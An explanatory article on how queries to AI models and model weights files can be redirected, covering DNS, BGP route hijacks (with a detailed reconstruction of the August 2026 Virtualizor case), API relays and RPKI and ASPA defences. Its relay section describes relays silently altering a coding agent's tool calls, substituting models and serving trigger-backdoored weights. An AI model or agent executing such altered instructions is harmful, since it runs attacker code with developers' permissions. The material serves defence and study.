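# Securing AI model traffic and weights against redirection to unauthorised servers

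## What path does a query to an AI model take, and where can it be diverted?

Most people who use a large AI model send their queries over the internet to servers that belong to its developer or to a hosting company. A model's endpoint is the network address where it accepts queries. A query's path to the endpoint depends on networks, directories and often other companies that neither the user nor the model's provider controls. Redirection means sending traffic to a server other than the one its sender or the provider intended, and it can happen at several of these points, often with no visible sign. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, can also be redirected when someone downloads or copies the weights file over the same networks, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model.

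### From the agent to the model

A coding agent is a program that sends a software task to a model and carries out the steps the model specifies. To reach the model, it needs an address. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a variable named ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL can supply that address. According to Anthropic's setup instructions, a user can set the variable in the command-line shell, where it lasts for one session, or in a settings file, which overrides the shell. An employer can also distribute it to every machine. The program's status screen shows the address, but a user has to check the screen to notice a change. Each request also carries a credential, typically an API key, which is a secret string the provider uses to identify and bill the customer.

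The address is usually a name, such as api.anthropic.com, but networks deliver packets using numeric addresses. The domain name system (DNS) translates the name into a number. The user's computer sends a request to a DNS server, which passes it along until it reaches the server responsible for that name. A false reply anywhere along this chain sends the query to an unauthorised server, even though the name is correct.

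The packets then have to be routed to their destination. Internet addresses are grouped into blocks called prefixes, and Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists 160.79.104.0/23 as one of the blocks where the company receives connections. An address of this type has 32 binary digits, and the number after the slash is how many of them all addresses in the block share. A /23 therefore leaves nine digits free and holds 2⁹, or 512, addresses; a /24 holds 256. IPinfo's *Autonomous System details* lists the same block under AS399358, Anthropic's autonomous system (AS), which is a network run by one operator and identified by its own number.

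By some counts, more than 80,000 such networks make up the internet, according to *What is BGP hijacking?*, an explainer from Cloudflare, which runs one of the larger ones. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which prefixes they can reach, and the protocol was built on the assumption that these announcements are true. When two announcements cover the same address, routers choose the one for the smaller block. An attacker can use this weakness to divert DNS lookups. In April 2018, according to Cloudflare, a false announcement drew in lookups meant for Amazon's DNS servers. The attackers replied with a wrong address for a cryptocurrency site, and visitors who logged in to the fake version lost about $152,000.

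When the packets reach a server, the client and server set up an encrypted connection using a protocol called TLS. The server presents a TLS certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that this server speaks for the domain name. Ordinarily the client sends its query and its key only after the certificate has passed a check, so a diversion to a server without a valid certificate causes little more than an outage. But the check only confirms that the server speaks for the domain name in the client's setting, so it doesn't help when someone has changed the setting to a name of their own. An impostor can also sometimes get a genuine certificate, as happened in the August 2026 hijack that Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) describes, where programs fetching software updates received no warning.

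Many queries reach the provider through an API relay, a service that accepts queries and forwards them to model providers. Papers also call it an LLM router or gateway. Companies' reasons for running one include keeping the provider's key off developers' machines, tracking usage, capping costs and logging requests, according to Anthropic, which says it does not audit third-party relay products. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people buy from outside relays for lower prices, easier payment, or access to models that providers do not sell in their region.

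*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens inside a relay. The relay checks the caller's credential, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, passes the answer back and records the usage. To do this, it ends the user's TLS connection and opens a second one to the provider, so the whole exchange exists in plain text on the relay's machine even when both connections are encrypted. The second connection also needs its own lookup, route and certificate check, none of which the user can see. Some relays buy from other relays. Wu and colleagues point out that a bad answer may then indicate that something went wrong without showing which company caused it.

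At the end of the path, a hosting company runs the model. For a closed model, this is the developer or a cloud partner. For an open-weight model, whose weights anybody may download, it can be any company with suitable hardware, and two hosts that advertise the same model may deliver rather different services. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of such hosts, defines a service by eight properties, including the model version, the host, the amount of text the host lets the model take in, and the time of measurement. The host's machine holds the weights in memory, computes the answer and sends it back through the same relay, though not always over the same networks, because BGP determines the return route separately.

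### From the publisher to the server

A weights file follows a similar path in the opposite direction. The publisher of an open-weight model uploads the file to a hub such as Hugging Face, a public library of models. A company that wants to run the model gives its name to a download program, which looks it up at the hub and fetches the files, often from a nearer mirror or cache. This transfer relies on DNS, BGP and TLS, just as a query does. The company keeps a copy in its own storage, from which each serving machine loads the model. Developers of closed models skip the public hub and move the file between their own data centres and those of their partners.

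The table puts both trips together.

| Step | Who controls it | How traffic can go astray | What the sender would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint setting | The user, the employer, anyone who can write to the settings file | Someone changes the address | An unfamiliar address on the status screen |
| Domain name lookup | DNS operators and the domain's owner | A false reply points to another server | Nothing, unless the certificate check fails |
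| Route across networks | Every autonomous system on the way | A network announces a prefix it has no right to, or passes on a route it should have kept back | Perhaps delay or an outage |
| TLS connection | The server's operator and the certificate authorities | An impostor obtains a valid certificate | Nothing; without a valid certificate, an error |
| API relay | The relay's operator, and any relay behind it | The operator picks another model or edits the exchange | Often nothing: the relay also supplies the model name and the bill |
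| Hosting company | The host | The host passes the query to another company or serves another version | Possibly a change in speed or quality |
| Machine running the model | Its administrator, or an intruder | A different model answers | Possibly weaker answers |
| Weights download | The publisher, the hub, mirror operators | A hub account, mirror or false server supplies another file | Nothing, unless the downloader checks the file against a trusted signature or fingerprint |
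| Weights in storage | The company that runs the servers | Someone with access sends a copy out | Unusual outbound traffic, if anyone measures it |

### Five harms

Reading queries is the hardest harm to notice. A coding agent's query can contain source code, internal documents and the output of earlier commands. A relay can store all of it and still return correct answers, so testing the answers won't reveal the copying.

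A thief who steals a key from diverted traffic can run up charges on the owner's account until the owner cancels the key, even if the diversion lasted only a minute. Anthropic explains that when someone changes only the address in Claude Code, a saved login remains the active credential, so the server at the new address receives it. The query may also contain passwords and cloud keys that the agent has found in its files.

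To alter answers, an attacker has to sit on the path and change the traffic, not just copy it. Serving a different model requires no editing of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on auditing relays, distinguishes substitution, where another model answers every request, from dilution, where it answers only some of them. The paper notes that the cause may be innocent, such as misconfiguration, or may be cost-cutting or misrepresentation. Dilution is harder to catch, because a customer who tests the service with a few questions may reach the genuine model each time.

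The fifth harm occurs when someone replaces or copies the file that holds the model's weights. Replacing the file changes every answer the server gives from then on. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary attacks on software suppliers, which plant a malicious program, whereas tampered weights change the behaviour of the model itself. The change may stay dormant, since models on public hubs can carry malicious behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Someone who copies a closed model's file leaves the original service untouched but can run the model without the developer's limits or monitoring. The developer has no way to recall the copy comparable to cancelling a stolen key.

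### When the answer is an instruction

A person who gets an altered answer in a chat window reads it before acting, but an agent may act on it at once. The agent's model replies partly in tool calls, which are structured instructions such as a shell command or a file edit. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request and other code runs it. In a coding agent, that code runs on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions, and Xie and colleagues note that one altered shell command is enough to let an attacker run code there.

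Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, represent a response as a pair, r = (r_txt, r_act), where r_txt is the explanation that the developer reads and r_act is the actions that the agent executes. A relay can change r_act and leave r_txt as it was, so the developer reads a sensible explanation that doesn't quite match what the agent is doing. This differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, and a well-trained model may refuse to follow them. Here the relay alters a harmless answer after the model has produced it, so the model's training can't prevent the change. When Fu and colleagues tried such alterations on four coding agents, none of the agents resisted them without added safeguards.

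Asking the user for permission before each command should help, but probably less than one would hope. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are likely safe, as Anthropic says, so the figure does not measure how many harmful ones get through, but it is consistent with people approving out of habit.

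### Hijacks, leaks and undisclosed forwarding

In a deliberate route hijack, someone who runs a network, or has broken into one, announces another party's prefix to receive its traffic. The 2018 theft began this way. Such an announcement can also be a mistake, as in 2008, when Pakistan Telecom changed its routes to block YouTube inside Pakistan. The change spread to the rest of the internet, and by Cloudflare's account YouTube was down for hours almost everywhere.

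In a route leak, which is a different kind of mistake, a network passes a genuine route to neighbours that should not have received it from that network. Herdes and Strickx (2026) describe one caused by their employer, Cloudflare, in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*. An automated change left a filter in Miami too permissive, and for 25 minutes the router there advertised routes to other companies' networks, including Meta's. At the peak, firewall rules discarded about 12 gigabits per second of the traffic this attracted. Outsiders cannot tell from route announcements whether a diversion is deliberate, and an accidental one exposes traffic to the networks along the way just as a deliberate one does. If TLS is intact, though, those networks see only encrypted data.

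In undisclosed forwarding, the query reaches the address in the user's settings and the certificate is genuine, but the operator at that address passes the query to another model or company without telling the customer. Route and certificate checks therefore pass. Whether the operator's handling of a query is acceptable depends on what the customer agreed to. Wu and colleagues count format conversion, caching and an accepted fallback model as normal service.

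A researcher put a decoy on the internet that posed as a server for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and advertised a few unremarkable models. Strangers soon connected and asked for models that the decoy had never offered. Somebody had apparently found the server and advertised it to clients as a much stronger model (Ullrich, 2026, *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026*). Whoever runs such a server can send those clients any reply, including commands for their agents to execute.

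## How does a false route announcement send traffic to an attacker?

In a route hijack, an attacker gives the networks between the user and the intended server false information about where the server's address is. The user's packets then arrive at somebody else's server, even though the user's settings are correct and the domain name lookup returns the correct address.

### Why networks accept a false route

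An autonomous system announces a prefix to the networks it connects to. Each of these adds its own number to the front of a list called the path and passes the announcement to its neighbours. A router several networks away receives a prefix and a path such as "A, B, C". The last network, C, is the origin, which supposedly holds the addresses. The basic protocol doesn't prove that C made the announcement, so B can make a false one by writing C's number at the end of the path.

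Transit providers, which carry other networks' traffic to the rest of the internet, can check routes outside the protocol by comparing their customers' announcements with regional registries' records of who holds which addresses. Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and cryptocurrencies* (2018) says this is tricky because there are more than 700,000 routes and chains of providers exchanging them. If even one provider skips the check, a false route may spread, because the provider's neighbours receive it from a network whose routes they normally accept.

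An attacker also needs a network to announce the false route from, and can get one by deceiving the people who run it. *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a July 2025 hijack that combined this kind of deception with a technical attack.

The genuine route is still being announced, so the attacker needs routers to prefer the false one. The attacker can achieve this by announcing a smaller block of addresses, because routers choose the route for the smallest block that contains the destination address. They compare other properties, such as the number of networks in the path, only between routes for the same block. The rule also has legitimate uses, such as letting the holder of a large block announce part of it separately to send that part's traffic over a different link.

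In August 2026, softaculous.com was hosted at 162.55.80.8. The German hosting company Hetzner normally announces 162.55.0.0/16, which covers all 65,536 addresses that begin with 162.55. The attacker announced 162.55.80.0/24, which covers only the 256 addresses that begin with 162.55.80. The website's address falls in both blocks, and a router that has both routes follows the more specific /24 route, however long its path. If the attacker had announced the whole /16, their route would have competed with Hetzner's on path length and been chosen mainly in networks close to their own. The /24 route was chosen wherever the announcement arrived. The other 255 /24 blocks in Hetzner's range kept working, so there was no large outage to draw attention.

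Even when a false announcement uses a smaller block, it may fail to reach much of the world. In April 2018, thieves diverted lookups away from Amazon's DNS servers by announcing halves of Amazon's address blocks. Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service from many cities, accepted the false routes in eleven of them, including Chicago, Sydney and Manila. Its service worked normally everywhere else.

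### The Virtualizor hijack

Softaculous sells software to web hosts, including Virtualizor, a control panel for creating and managing virtual servers. In August 2026, the Virtualizor update server and the site where customers log in and pay had IP addresses inside Hetzner's block.

At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a route for 162.55.80.0/24 appeared in routing tables that had previously held only the /16. Virtualizor's incident report gives one of the recorded paths as 20912 6204 62390 24940. The path reads from right to left, starting with the supposed origin, 24940, which is Hetzner. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026) identifies the next network, 62390, as NexonHost, a Romanian hosting network. The number 6204 belongs to Zet.net, a transit provider, and 20912 belongs to a network that received the route further on.

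Hetzner had made no such announcement. In *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, Madory (2026) thinks the route probably started at NexonHost, either because someone had broken in or because a customer exploited gaps in its security. The attacker left Hetzner's number at the end of the path, so NexonHost looked like an ordinary network passing on a Hetzner route. The forgery also passed the check against signed records, because Hetzner's ROA permitted blocks as small as a /24. An older kind of filter might have caught it, because neither NexonHost nor Zet.net listed Hetzner among the networks whose routes it carries. A transit provider filtering against those lists would have dropped the announcement at the first step.

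The diverted traffic was of little use to the attacker without a certificate, because Virtualizor's update program connects over TLS. The attacker asked Let's Encrypt, a public certificate authority, for a certificate covering 26 Softaculous domain names. Let's Encrypt tests such requests by contacting the server at the domain. Its test traffic also followed the false route, so the attacker's machine passed the test. After that, any program that connected to the attacker's machine received a valid certificate for the right name.

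A signature on the update package itself would still have exposed the fake, but the update program did not check for one. SecurityWeek's *Malicious Virtualizor Update Served via BGP Hijacking* (2026) reports that Softaculous has since begun signing all its packages. On machines that installed the fake update, the malicious code ran with full administrator rights and added a login key the attackers controlled, according to Хакер's *BGP-атака позволила распространить вредоносные обновления Virtualizor* (2026). The attackers could therefore return after the routes recovered. These machines were hypervisors, each running many customers' virtual servers.

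Attackers had combined the same steps before, in 2022, when someone hijacked a route to get a certificate and then sent users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, a malicious script over an encrypted connection. Madory takes this account from Henry Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton, who point out that the exchange was using TLS properly. APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022) reports that attackers took about $235,000 in a hijack on 17 August 2022 against Celer Bridge, a service for converting one cryptocurrency into another.

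### How much traffic went astray

Softaculous later measured the hijack from public records. RIPE, the European address registry, collects routing tables from 368 networks around the world, most of them large transit networks and internet exchanges. At ten-minute intervals during the incident, Softaculous counted how many of the 368 would have sent traffic for the /24 through NexonHost.

| Time (UTC) | Networks following the false route | Networks following Hetzner's own /24 | What was happening |
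|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August, 21:00 | 271 | 0 | The first wave begins |
| 29 August, 03:00 | 1 | 0 | The false route has almost vanished |
| 29 August, 08:00 | 262 | 0 | It is back |
| 29 August, 09:00 | 0 | 359 | Hetzner has announced the /24 itself |
| 29 August, 15:00 | 0 | 0 | Hetzner has withdrawn its /24, so only the /16 remains |
| 29 August, 20:00 | 270 | 0 | The second wave begins |
| 30 August, 06:10 | 0 | 349 | Hetzner has announced the /24 again |

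The incident lasted about 33 hours. While a wave was active, the median count was 266 of the 368 networks (72%), and the highest was 272. The average over the whole period was about 28%.

The 11-hour lull between the waves explains only part of that drop. If 72% of the networks had followed the false route through all 22 hours of the two waves, the average would have been 0.72 × 22/33, or 48%. An average of 28% corresponds to only about 13 hours at 72%. Most of the shortfall comes from the first night, when the readings show just one or two networks following the false route for more than four and a half hours. The route kept appearing and disappearing, with some 10,600 withdrawals on record. Many transit providers automatically suppress such unstable routes to keep their routers stable, and this was probably the most effective protection Softaculous had that night. The readings may exaggerate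 the lull, though, because RIPE stores complete tables only every eight hours, and readings reconstructed between those points can miss some networks when a route is this unstable.

These are also percentages of networks, not of traffic, so a network with ten million users counts the same as one with a thousand. The comparison with Hetzner's own /24, which reached 363 of the 368 networks at its peak, is more informative. Madory saw a similar difference in reach and attributes it to filtering by some networks. But all 368 carried the false route at some moment, so permanent filters can't account for all of the difference. The suppression of unstable routes probably accounts for some of it.

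Hetzner responded by announcing the same /24 itself at 08:44 on 29 August, almost twelve hours after the diversion began and after repeated complaints from Softaculous. The two routes now covered a block of the same size, so networks could again choose between them by path length, and the forged path already included NexonHost and Zet.net before it reached anyone else. The number of diverted networks fell from 211 to zero within twenty minutes. Hetzner withdrew its announcement around 14:10. The false route was back by 19:55 and stayed in circulation until Hetzner announced the /24 again at 05:45 the next morning. Judging by this timeline, leaving the first announcement in place would very likely have prevented most of the second wave.

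### Few victims, and no list of them

A Virtualizor server received the malicious package only if it checked for updates while its own network was following the false route and finished the download before the route changed again. Softaculous believes that this happened to a handful of servers. The only outside count comes from the hosting company AlbaHost, which examined 34 of its Virtualizor hypervisors and found signs of the attack on five, Хакер reports. AlbaHost may have been hit unusually hard, but with five affected servers at a single customer, Softaculous's estimate looks too low.

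Softaculous cannot determine who downloaded the package, because diverted requests went to the attacker's machine instead of its own, and only the attacker has a complete record of them. Missing requests would also be hard to spot, because an update program makes contact only occasionally. The company therefore told every Virtualizor operator to search for traces of the attack and replace their API keys. It also told customers who had logged in to its site during those 33 hours to change their passwords.

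### Bitcoin miners working for an impostor

Less than three months later, hijackers used small blocks against Bitcoin miners that had no certificate check. Bitcoin miners are computers that earn bitcoin by searching for rare numerical results. Most join a pool, which hands out the work and divides the rewards. According to In Bitcoin We Trust's *1,600 Bitcoin Mining Sites Were Hijacked Without Hacking a Single Miner* (2026), the pool operator Braiins identified 24 hijacks between 7 and 20 November in its 25 November 2026 report, *SECURITY ALERT: Bitcoin Hashrate Hijacking Detected on Stratum V1*.

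Stratum V1, a protocol from 2012, still carries most of the world's cryptocurrency mining traffic. It sends everything in plain text and gives miners no way to verify that a server belongs to their pool. According to La Nación (2026), the pool's network provider was announcing a block of 4,096 addresses on 20 November when somebody else announced a block of 256 inside it. The smaller block included the address miners connect to.

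Torpey reports in *Hackers Have Been Remotely Hijacking Bitcoin Miners' Computing Power* that the impostor's server accepted any username and password. It gave the miners' machines genuine work copied from a different large pool, then submitted their results to that pool under the attackers' own account, so the attackers received the earnings. Meanwhile, the machines ran at full power and were connected to the usual name and address.

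The hijacks grew quickly. Braiins recorded 19 from 7 to 12 November, mostly in Brazil and Argentina, each affecting 120 to 400 mining sites. The four on 20 November, mostly in Europe, each affected 1,050 to 1,600 sites and lasted between 6 and 49 minutes. The diverted computing power rose about elevenfold, from at most 174 petahashes per second to 1.9 exahashes per second, or 1.9 million million million attempts every second. A site can hold many machines, and the same site may appear in several episodes, so the counts can't be meaningfully added together.

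Braiins interprets the growth as "testing the waters", as quoted in The Block's *Bitcoin miners hit by hashrate hijacking attack exploiting unencrypted connections* (2026). That is plausible, but more so if one group was behind both waves, and Braiins has not confirmed that the two are connected. The takings were small. Torpey cites an estimate by the news site CoinDesk that the work diverted in all the episodes was worth less than $17,000. Braiins also found false announcements for address blocks that serve most of the other large pools, some still visible on 22 November, so its own miners were probably not the only target.

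Some signs were visible to the operators. A pool tells each miner how rare a result must be before the miner reports it, and logs from three machines in Brazil showed a value of 536,870,912, which is 32 times the highest value Braiins's pool ever assigns (16,777,216). In one episode, the pool also saw more than 1,000 sites disconnect in the same second. Miners keep a connection open all day, so Braiins could count its missing customers, which Softaculous could not do.

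The lack of encryption also explains how a six-minute hijack could be worthwhile. The attackers in August had to get a certificate and then wait for update checks, whereas the impostor pool started using the miners as soon as they reconnected. A short diversion can also have lasting effects. In 2014, hijackers took about $83,000 in cryptocurrency over four months by sending miners to a false pool. The original investigation, which Sophos now hosts, found that the false pool sent each machine a command to reconnect. Pools use this command to move miners to another server, and a miner that follows it can stay connected to the impostor after the false route has gone.

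Braiins recommends Stratum V2, which encrypts the connection and lets a miner verify the pool's identity. The older protocol over TLS also works, but only on machines whose software checks the certificate.

### What this could mean for a model endpoint

Hijacks on the scale of the Virtualizor case are rare. The network security company Curator counted one global hijack and eleven global route leaks in the third quarter of 2026, according to CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026). The number of networks responsible for hijacks of any size was 38.2% lower than a year before.

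As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a route hijack against a major model API. The closest is a message to a mailing list for network operators, *[BGP Hijack] AS202734 hijacked multiple Chinese Carriers on May 16-17* (2026), which accuses one network of announcing 3,948 prefixes that belonged to others, including addresses of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Huawei Cloud. All three companies sell access to AI models among many other services, but the message names no model endpoint. The lack of reports is mildly reassuring at best, because a brief diversion that ended in certificate errors would look to most customers like an ordinary outage.

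Suppose a provider announces a block of 4,096 addresses that contains its model's endpoint, and an attacker gets a false route into circulation for 256 of them, including the endpoint's. A coding agent looks up the endpoint's name and receives the correct address, but its packets go to the attacker's server. If that server has a certificate for the name, obtained as in August, it can read the query and the API key; otherwise it causes only an outage. It could pass the query to the real provider and return the real answer, and the developer might notice a slight delay at most. It could also add a command to the answer, which the agent might carry out much as Virtualizor's program installed an unsigned update. The timing would suit the attacker better than it did in August, because a busy endpoint receives queries all the time and even six minutes could yield many keys. A company that reaches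 its own model server over the internet without encryption would be in the same position as the miners, and the attacker would not need a certificate.

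## How much do signed route announcements prevent?

The regional address registries run the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records that networks can use to check BGP announcements. The holder of a block of addresses can publish a Route Origin Authorization (ROA) in it. A ROA contains a prefix, the number of the autonomous system that may announce it, and optionally a maximum length, which sets how small a piece of the prefix that system may announce separately. Other networks use a separate computer to download these records, check their signatures, and pass the results to their routers. The routers then compare incoming announcements with the ROAs, which is called route origin validation (ROV).

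### The ROV rule

Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, define the rule exactly. Take a ROA for a prefix of length m, with maximum length M and autonomous system A, and an announcement for a prefix of length n whose path ends in the origin O. The ROA covers the announcement if n ≥ m and the two prefixes agree in their first m binary digits. In other words, the announced block is the ROA's block or lies inside it. The ROA matches the announcement if it covers it and, in addition, n ≤ M and O = A. There are three possible results:

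- Valid: at least one ROA matches the announcement.
- Invalid: at least one ROA covers the announcement, but none matches it.
- NotFound, or unknown: no ROA covers the announcement.

Each network decides what to do with the result. A network that enforces ROV rejects Invalid routes but still accepts NotFound ones, because rejecting those too would cut it off from about a third of the internet's addresses.

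During the Virtualizor hijack, Hetzner's ROA authorised AS24940 to announce a /16 prefix beginning with 162.55, or any part of it down to a /24. The attacker announced a /24 within that prefix and put Hetzner's AS number at the end of the path, so the forged announcement matched the ROA and the result was Valid. If the ROA's maximum length had been 16, the result would have been Invalid because a /24 exceeds that limit.

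| Announcement | Result with maximum length 24 | Result with maximum length 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzner's own 162.55.0.0/16 | Valid | Valid |
| The forged 162.55.80.0/24, ending in Hetzner's number | Valid | Invalid |
| The same /24 ending in NexonHost's number | Invalid | Invalid |
| A forged 162.55.0.0/16, ending in Hetzner's number | Valid | Valid |
| Hetzner's own 162.55.80.0/24, announced to end the hijack | Valid | Invalid |

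The forged /24 and Hetzner's own /24 get the same result in both columns because ROV uses only the prefix and the last AS number in the path, and neither shows who sent the announcement.

### Loose maximum lengths

Hetzner's ROA had set a maximum length of 24 since at least March 2021, according to RIPE records in *The route hijack RPKI called valid* (2026), a reconstruction of the case by the network company Everywan. The value changed to 16 on 2 September 2026, three days after the hijack ended. Hetzner has not publicly explained the change. Under the old setting, the ROA authorised 511 announcements: the /16 itself, its two halves, its four quarters and so on down to 256 /24s. This is convenient for a company that may want to route part of its block differently at short notice. But Hetzner was announcing only the /16, so the other 510 authorised announcements were unused.

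Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (RFC 9319), advise against such "loose" ROAs and recommend minimal ones, which list only the prefixes that a network announces. A forged route for an authorised but unused block has no genuine route of the same size to compete with, so it spreads as widely as if there were no ROA at all. In measurements from June 2017, 12% of the prefixes in ROAs had a maximum length greater than their own length, and 84% of those were open to this attack. About one prefix in ten was therefore exposed, though the figures are nine years old. Operators can fix this by leaving the maximum length blank, which has the same effect as setting it to the prefix's own length.

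Some companies can't make their ROAs fully minimal. A company under a flood of junk traffic may pay a protection service to announce the affected address block, filter the traffic and forward the rest. New ROAs spread more slowly than BGP announcements, so the company has to sign one for the service in advance. When there is no flood, the block is authorised but unused, and a hijacker can announce it by forging the service's AS number. Gilad and colleagues accept this risk but want the ROA to list only the blocks the service would announce. A model provider that buys such protection faces the same risk.

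Minimal ROAs can also obstruct the response to a hijack. Hetzner stopped each wave by announcing the /24 itself, and Everywan points out that this announcement was Valid only because the ROA was loose. With a minimal ROA, networks that enforce ROV would have rejected Hetzner's /24, but they would also have rejected the forged one and kept following the /16 to Hetzner. Only networks that don't enforce ROV would have needed Hetzner's /24, and enforcing networks along the way might have kept it from reaching those networks, as Gilad and colleagues concede. Gilad and colleagues still recommend minimal ROAs. Everywan adds the sensible condition that someone at the company must be able to reissue the ROA at any hour.

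### Would a strict ROA have stopped the attack?

Mohapatra and colleagues, who wrote the ROV standard, warn that an attacker can defeat it by forging the origin, and describe it more as protection against misconfiguration than as security in the strong sense. Madory largely agrees that it works by limiting the spread of innocent mistakes. CNews reports that the number of hijacking networks fell by 38.2%, which Curator credits to ROAs. The number responsible for route leaks, which ROAs can't detect because the origin is genuine, fell by only 6.4%. The comparison is not controlled, but if operators had simply become more careful, leaks should have fallen more.

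However, Madory also argues that a strict ROA at Hetzner would have limited the spread of this hijack enough for certificate checks to catch it. Let's Encrypt tests a request from several places on the internet, a practice called Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC), but the false route had spread so widely that the tests all gave the same result. Antonis Chariton (2026) was "almost certain", in a post to the RIPE routing group's mailing list, that a ROA for the /16 alone would have prevented the certificate. Herdes (2026), a network engineer at Cloudflare, wrote more cautiously that the hijack would at the very least have been much less effective.

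These two views are compatible. A strict ROA doesn't stop anyone from forging the origin, but it removes the advantage of announcing a smaller block. The attacker could still have announced the /24, but as an Invalid route. According to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026), a typical Invalid route is visible from 2 of the company's vantage points, against 596 for an ordinary route. Some Invalid routes are probably local mistakes that would never have travelled far, so ROV may not explain the whole difference. Still, if the attacker's route had a similarly small reach, tests from several places would very likely have given different results.

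The attacker could instead have forged a route for the whole /16, which would have been Valid but would have had to compete with Hetzner's own route. According to Chariton, the rightful holder has a shorter path, probably a higher preference in neighbouring networks, and an older route, which helps where routers use age to break a tie. The attacker would also have attracted traffic for the whole block, perhaps more than their equipment could handle, and Hetzner's other customers would have noticed. This case is harder to judge because a forged /16 would still win in some networks, possibly including ones from which a certificate authority tests, and it would have to win there only for as long as the test takes. "Almost certain" therefore seems right for the /24 and a little strong for the /16. In either case, it is unlikely that 72% of networks would have followed the false route for hours.

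### Filtering customers' announcements

Older filters could have stopped the forged /24 at Zet.net regardless of how strict Hetzner's ROA was. The transit provider keeps a list of permitted prefixes for each customer, built from registry records or ROAs, and rejects any other prefix that customer announces. MANRS, an industry initiative on routing security, has asked transit providers to filter this way for a decade.

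After Zet.net accepted the route, the route spread through sixteen neighbouring networks, most often Orange and GTT, none of which stopped it, according to Ipregistry. Filtering is harder for networks as large as Orange and GTT because they would also need correct lists for their customers' customers. Many large carriers protect one another through Peerlock, an arrangement in which each tells the others which networks may carry its routes. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) describes Peerlock as a laborious manual process.

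A customer filter also depends on the provider knowing who its customer is. In the July 2025 hijack, the attacker used forged documents to buy transit under another company's AS number. A filter built from that number's records would have let the victim's prefixes through. The announcements lasted about 20, 15 and 5 minutes on three days and reached only a small part of the internet. APNIC interprets this as reconnaissance. According to LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, investigators at first suspected the small internet provider whose number the attacker had used, and later apologised to it.

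### Checking the path with ASPA

An Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is a signed list of the networks from which an autonomous system buys transit. With enough of these lists, a router can check whether an announced path is commercially plausible. Routes normally climb from customers to their providers, may cross one link between peers (networks that exchange traffic as equals), and then descend from providers to customers. A route that descends and then climbs again is almost always a leak or a forgery, because a network along it would be carrying traffic between two of its own providers.

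Azimov and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure:

1. The router removes repeated numbers from the path and counts the remaining networks. Call the total N.
2. Starting at the origin, it counts how many networks could form an unbroken climb. The count ends at the first network whose signed list omits the next network in the path. A network with no list doesn't end the count.
3. If the route came from a customer or a peer, the whole path should be a climb, so the route is Invalid if the count is less than N.
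4. If the route came from a provider, the path may also contain a descent. The router makes the same count from its own end of the path, and the route is Invalid if the two counts add up to less than N.
5. If the route is not Invalid, the router counts again, this time also stopping at any network with no list. If these stricter counts fall short of N, the result is Unknown, and otherwise it is Valid. Routers should treat Unknown routes like Valid ones.

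The forged path "6204 62390 24940" contains three networks, so N = 3. None of them had signed an ASPA in August. The table shows how a router next to Zet.net (6204) would have classified the path, depending on which networks had signed.

| Who has signed a list | Zet.net is the receiver's | Longest possible climb and descent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Customer or peer | 3 | Unknown, so accepted |
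| Hetzner | Customer or peer | 1 | Invalid |
| Hetzner | Provider | 1 + 3 = 4 | Unknown, so accepted |
| Hetzner and Zet.net | Provider | 1 + 1 = 2 | Invalid |

If Hetzner had signed a list of its providers, NexonHost (62390) would not have been on it, so Zet.net could have rejected the route on arrival. Zet.net's own providers, which include Cogent, Arelion, NTT, GTT and Orange, could also have rejected the route, and without them it would have had little way to spread.

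Ipregistry gives ASPA's result for the forged route simply as Invalid, which overstates the protection for Zet.net's customers. From their position, the path could be genuine, because Hetzner and NexonHost do exchange traffic directly and NexonHost might have been selling transit to Zet.net. Only Zet.net's own list of providers could rule that out. Bruijnzeels (2025), of RIPE's registry, describes a similar case in which a network at the edge of the internet accepts a hijack of a smaller address block even though the victim has signed an ASPA. Under Azimov and colleagues' rule, that route becomes Invalid once the backbone network on the path has signed a statement that it has no providers.

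Hijackers can also adapt by writing one of the victim's genuine providers into the path next to the victim, so that the first step up from the victim matches its signed list. APNIC (2026) notes that this makes the path longer and the attack less attractive. That is true when a genuine route for the same block is competing, but in August there was none, so a longer path would not have hindered the attacker. Adding an ASPA to a loose ROA would therefore have been a weaker defence than it looks, unless Hetzner's providers had signed lists too. Hijackers can hide this kind of forgery until every network from the victim up to the top of the hierarchy has signed. Even then, a provider can forge its own customers' routes, and Azimov and colleagues rely on contracts to deal with that.

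### Hijackers who leave themselves out of the path

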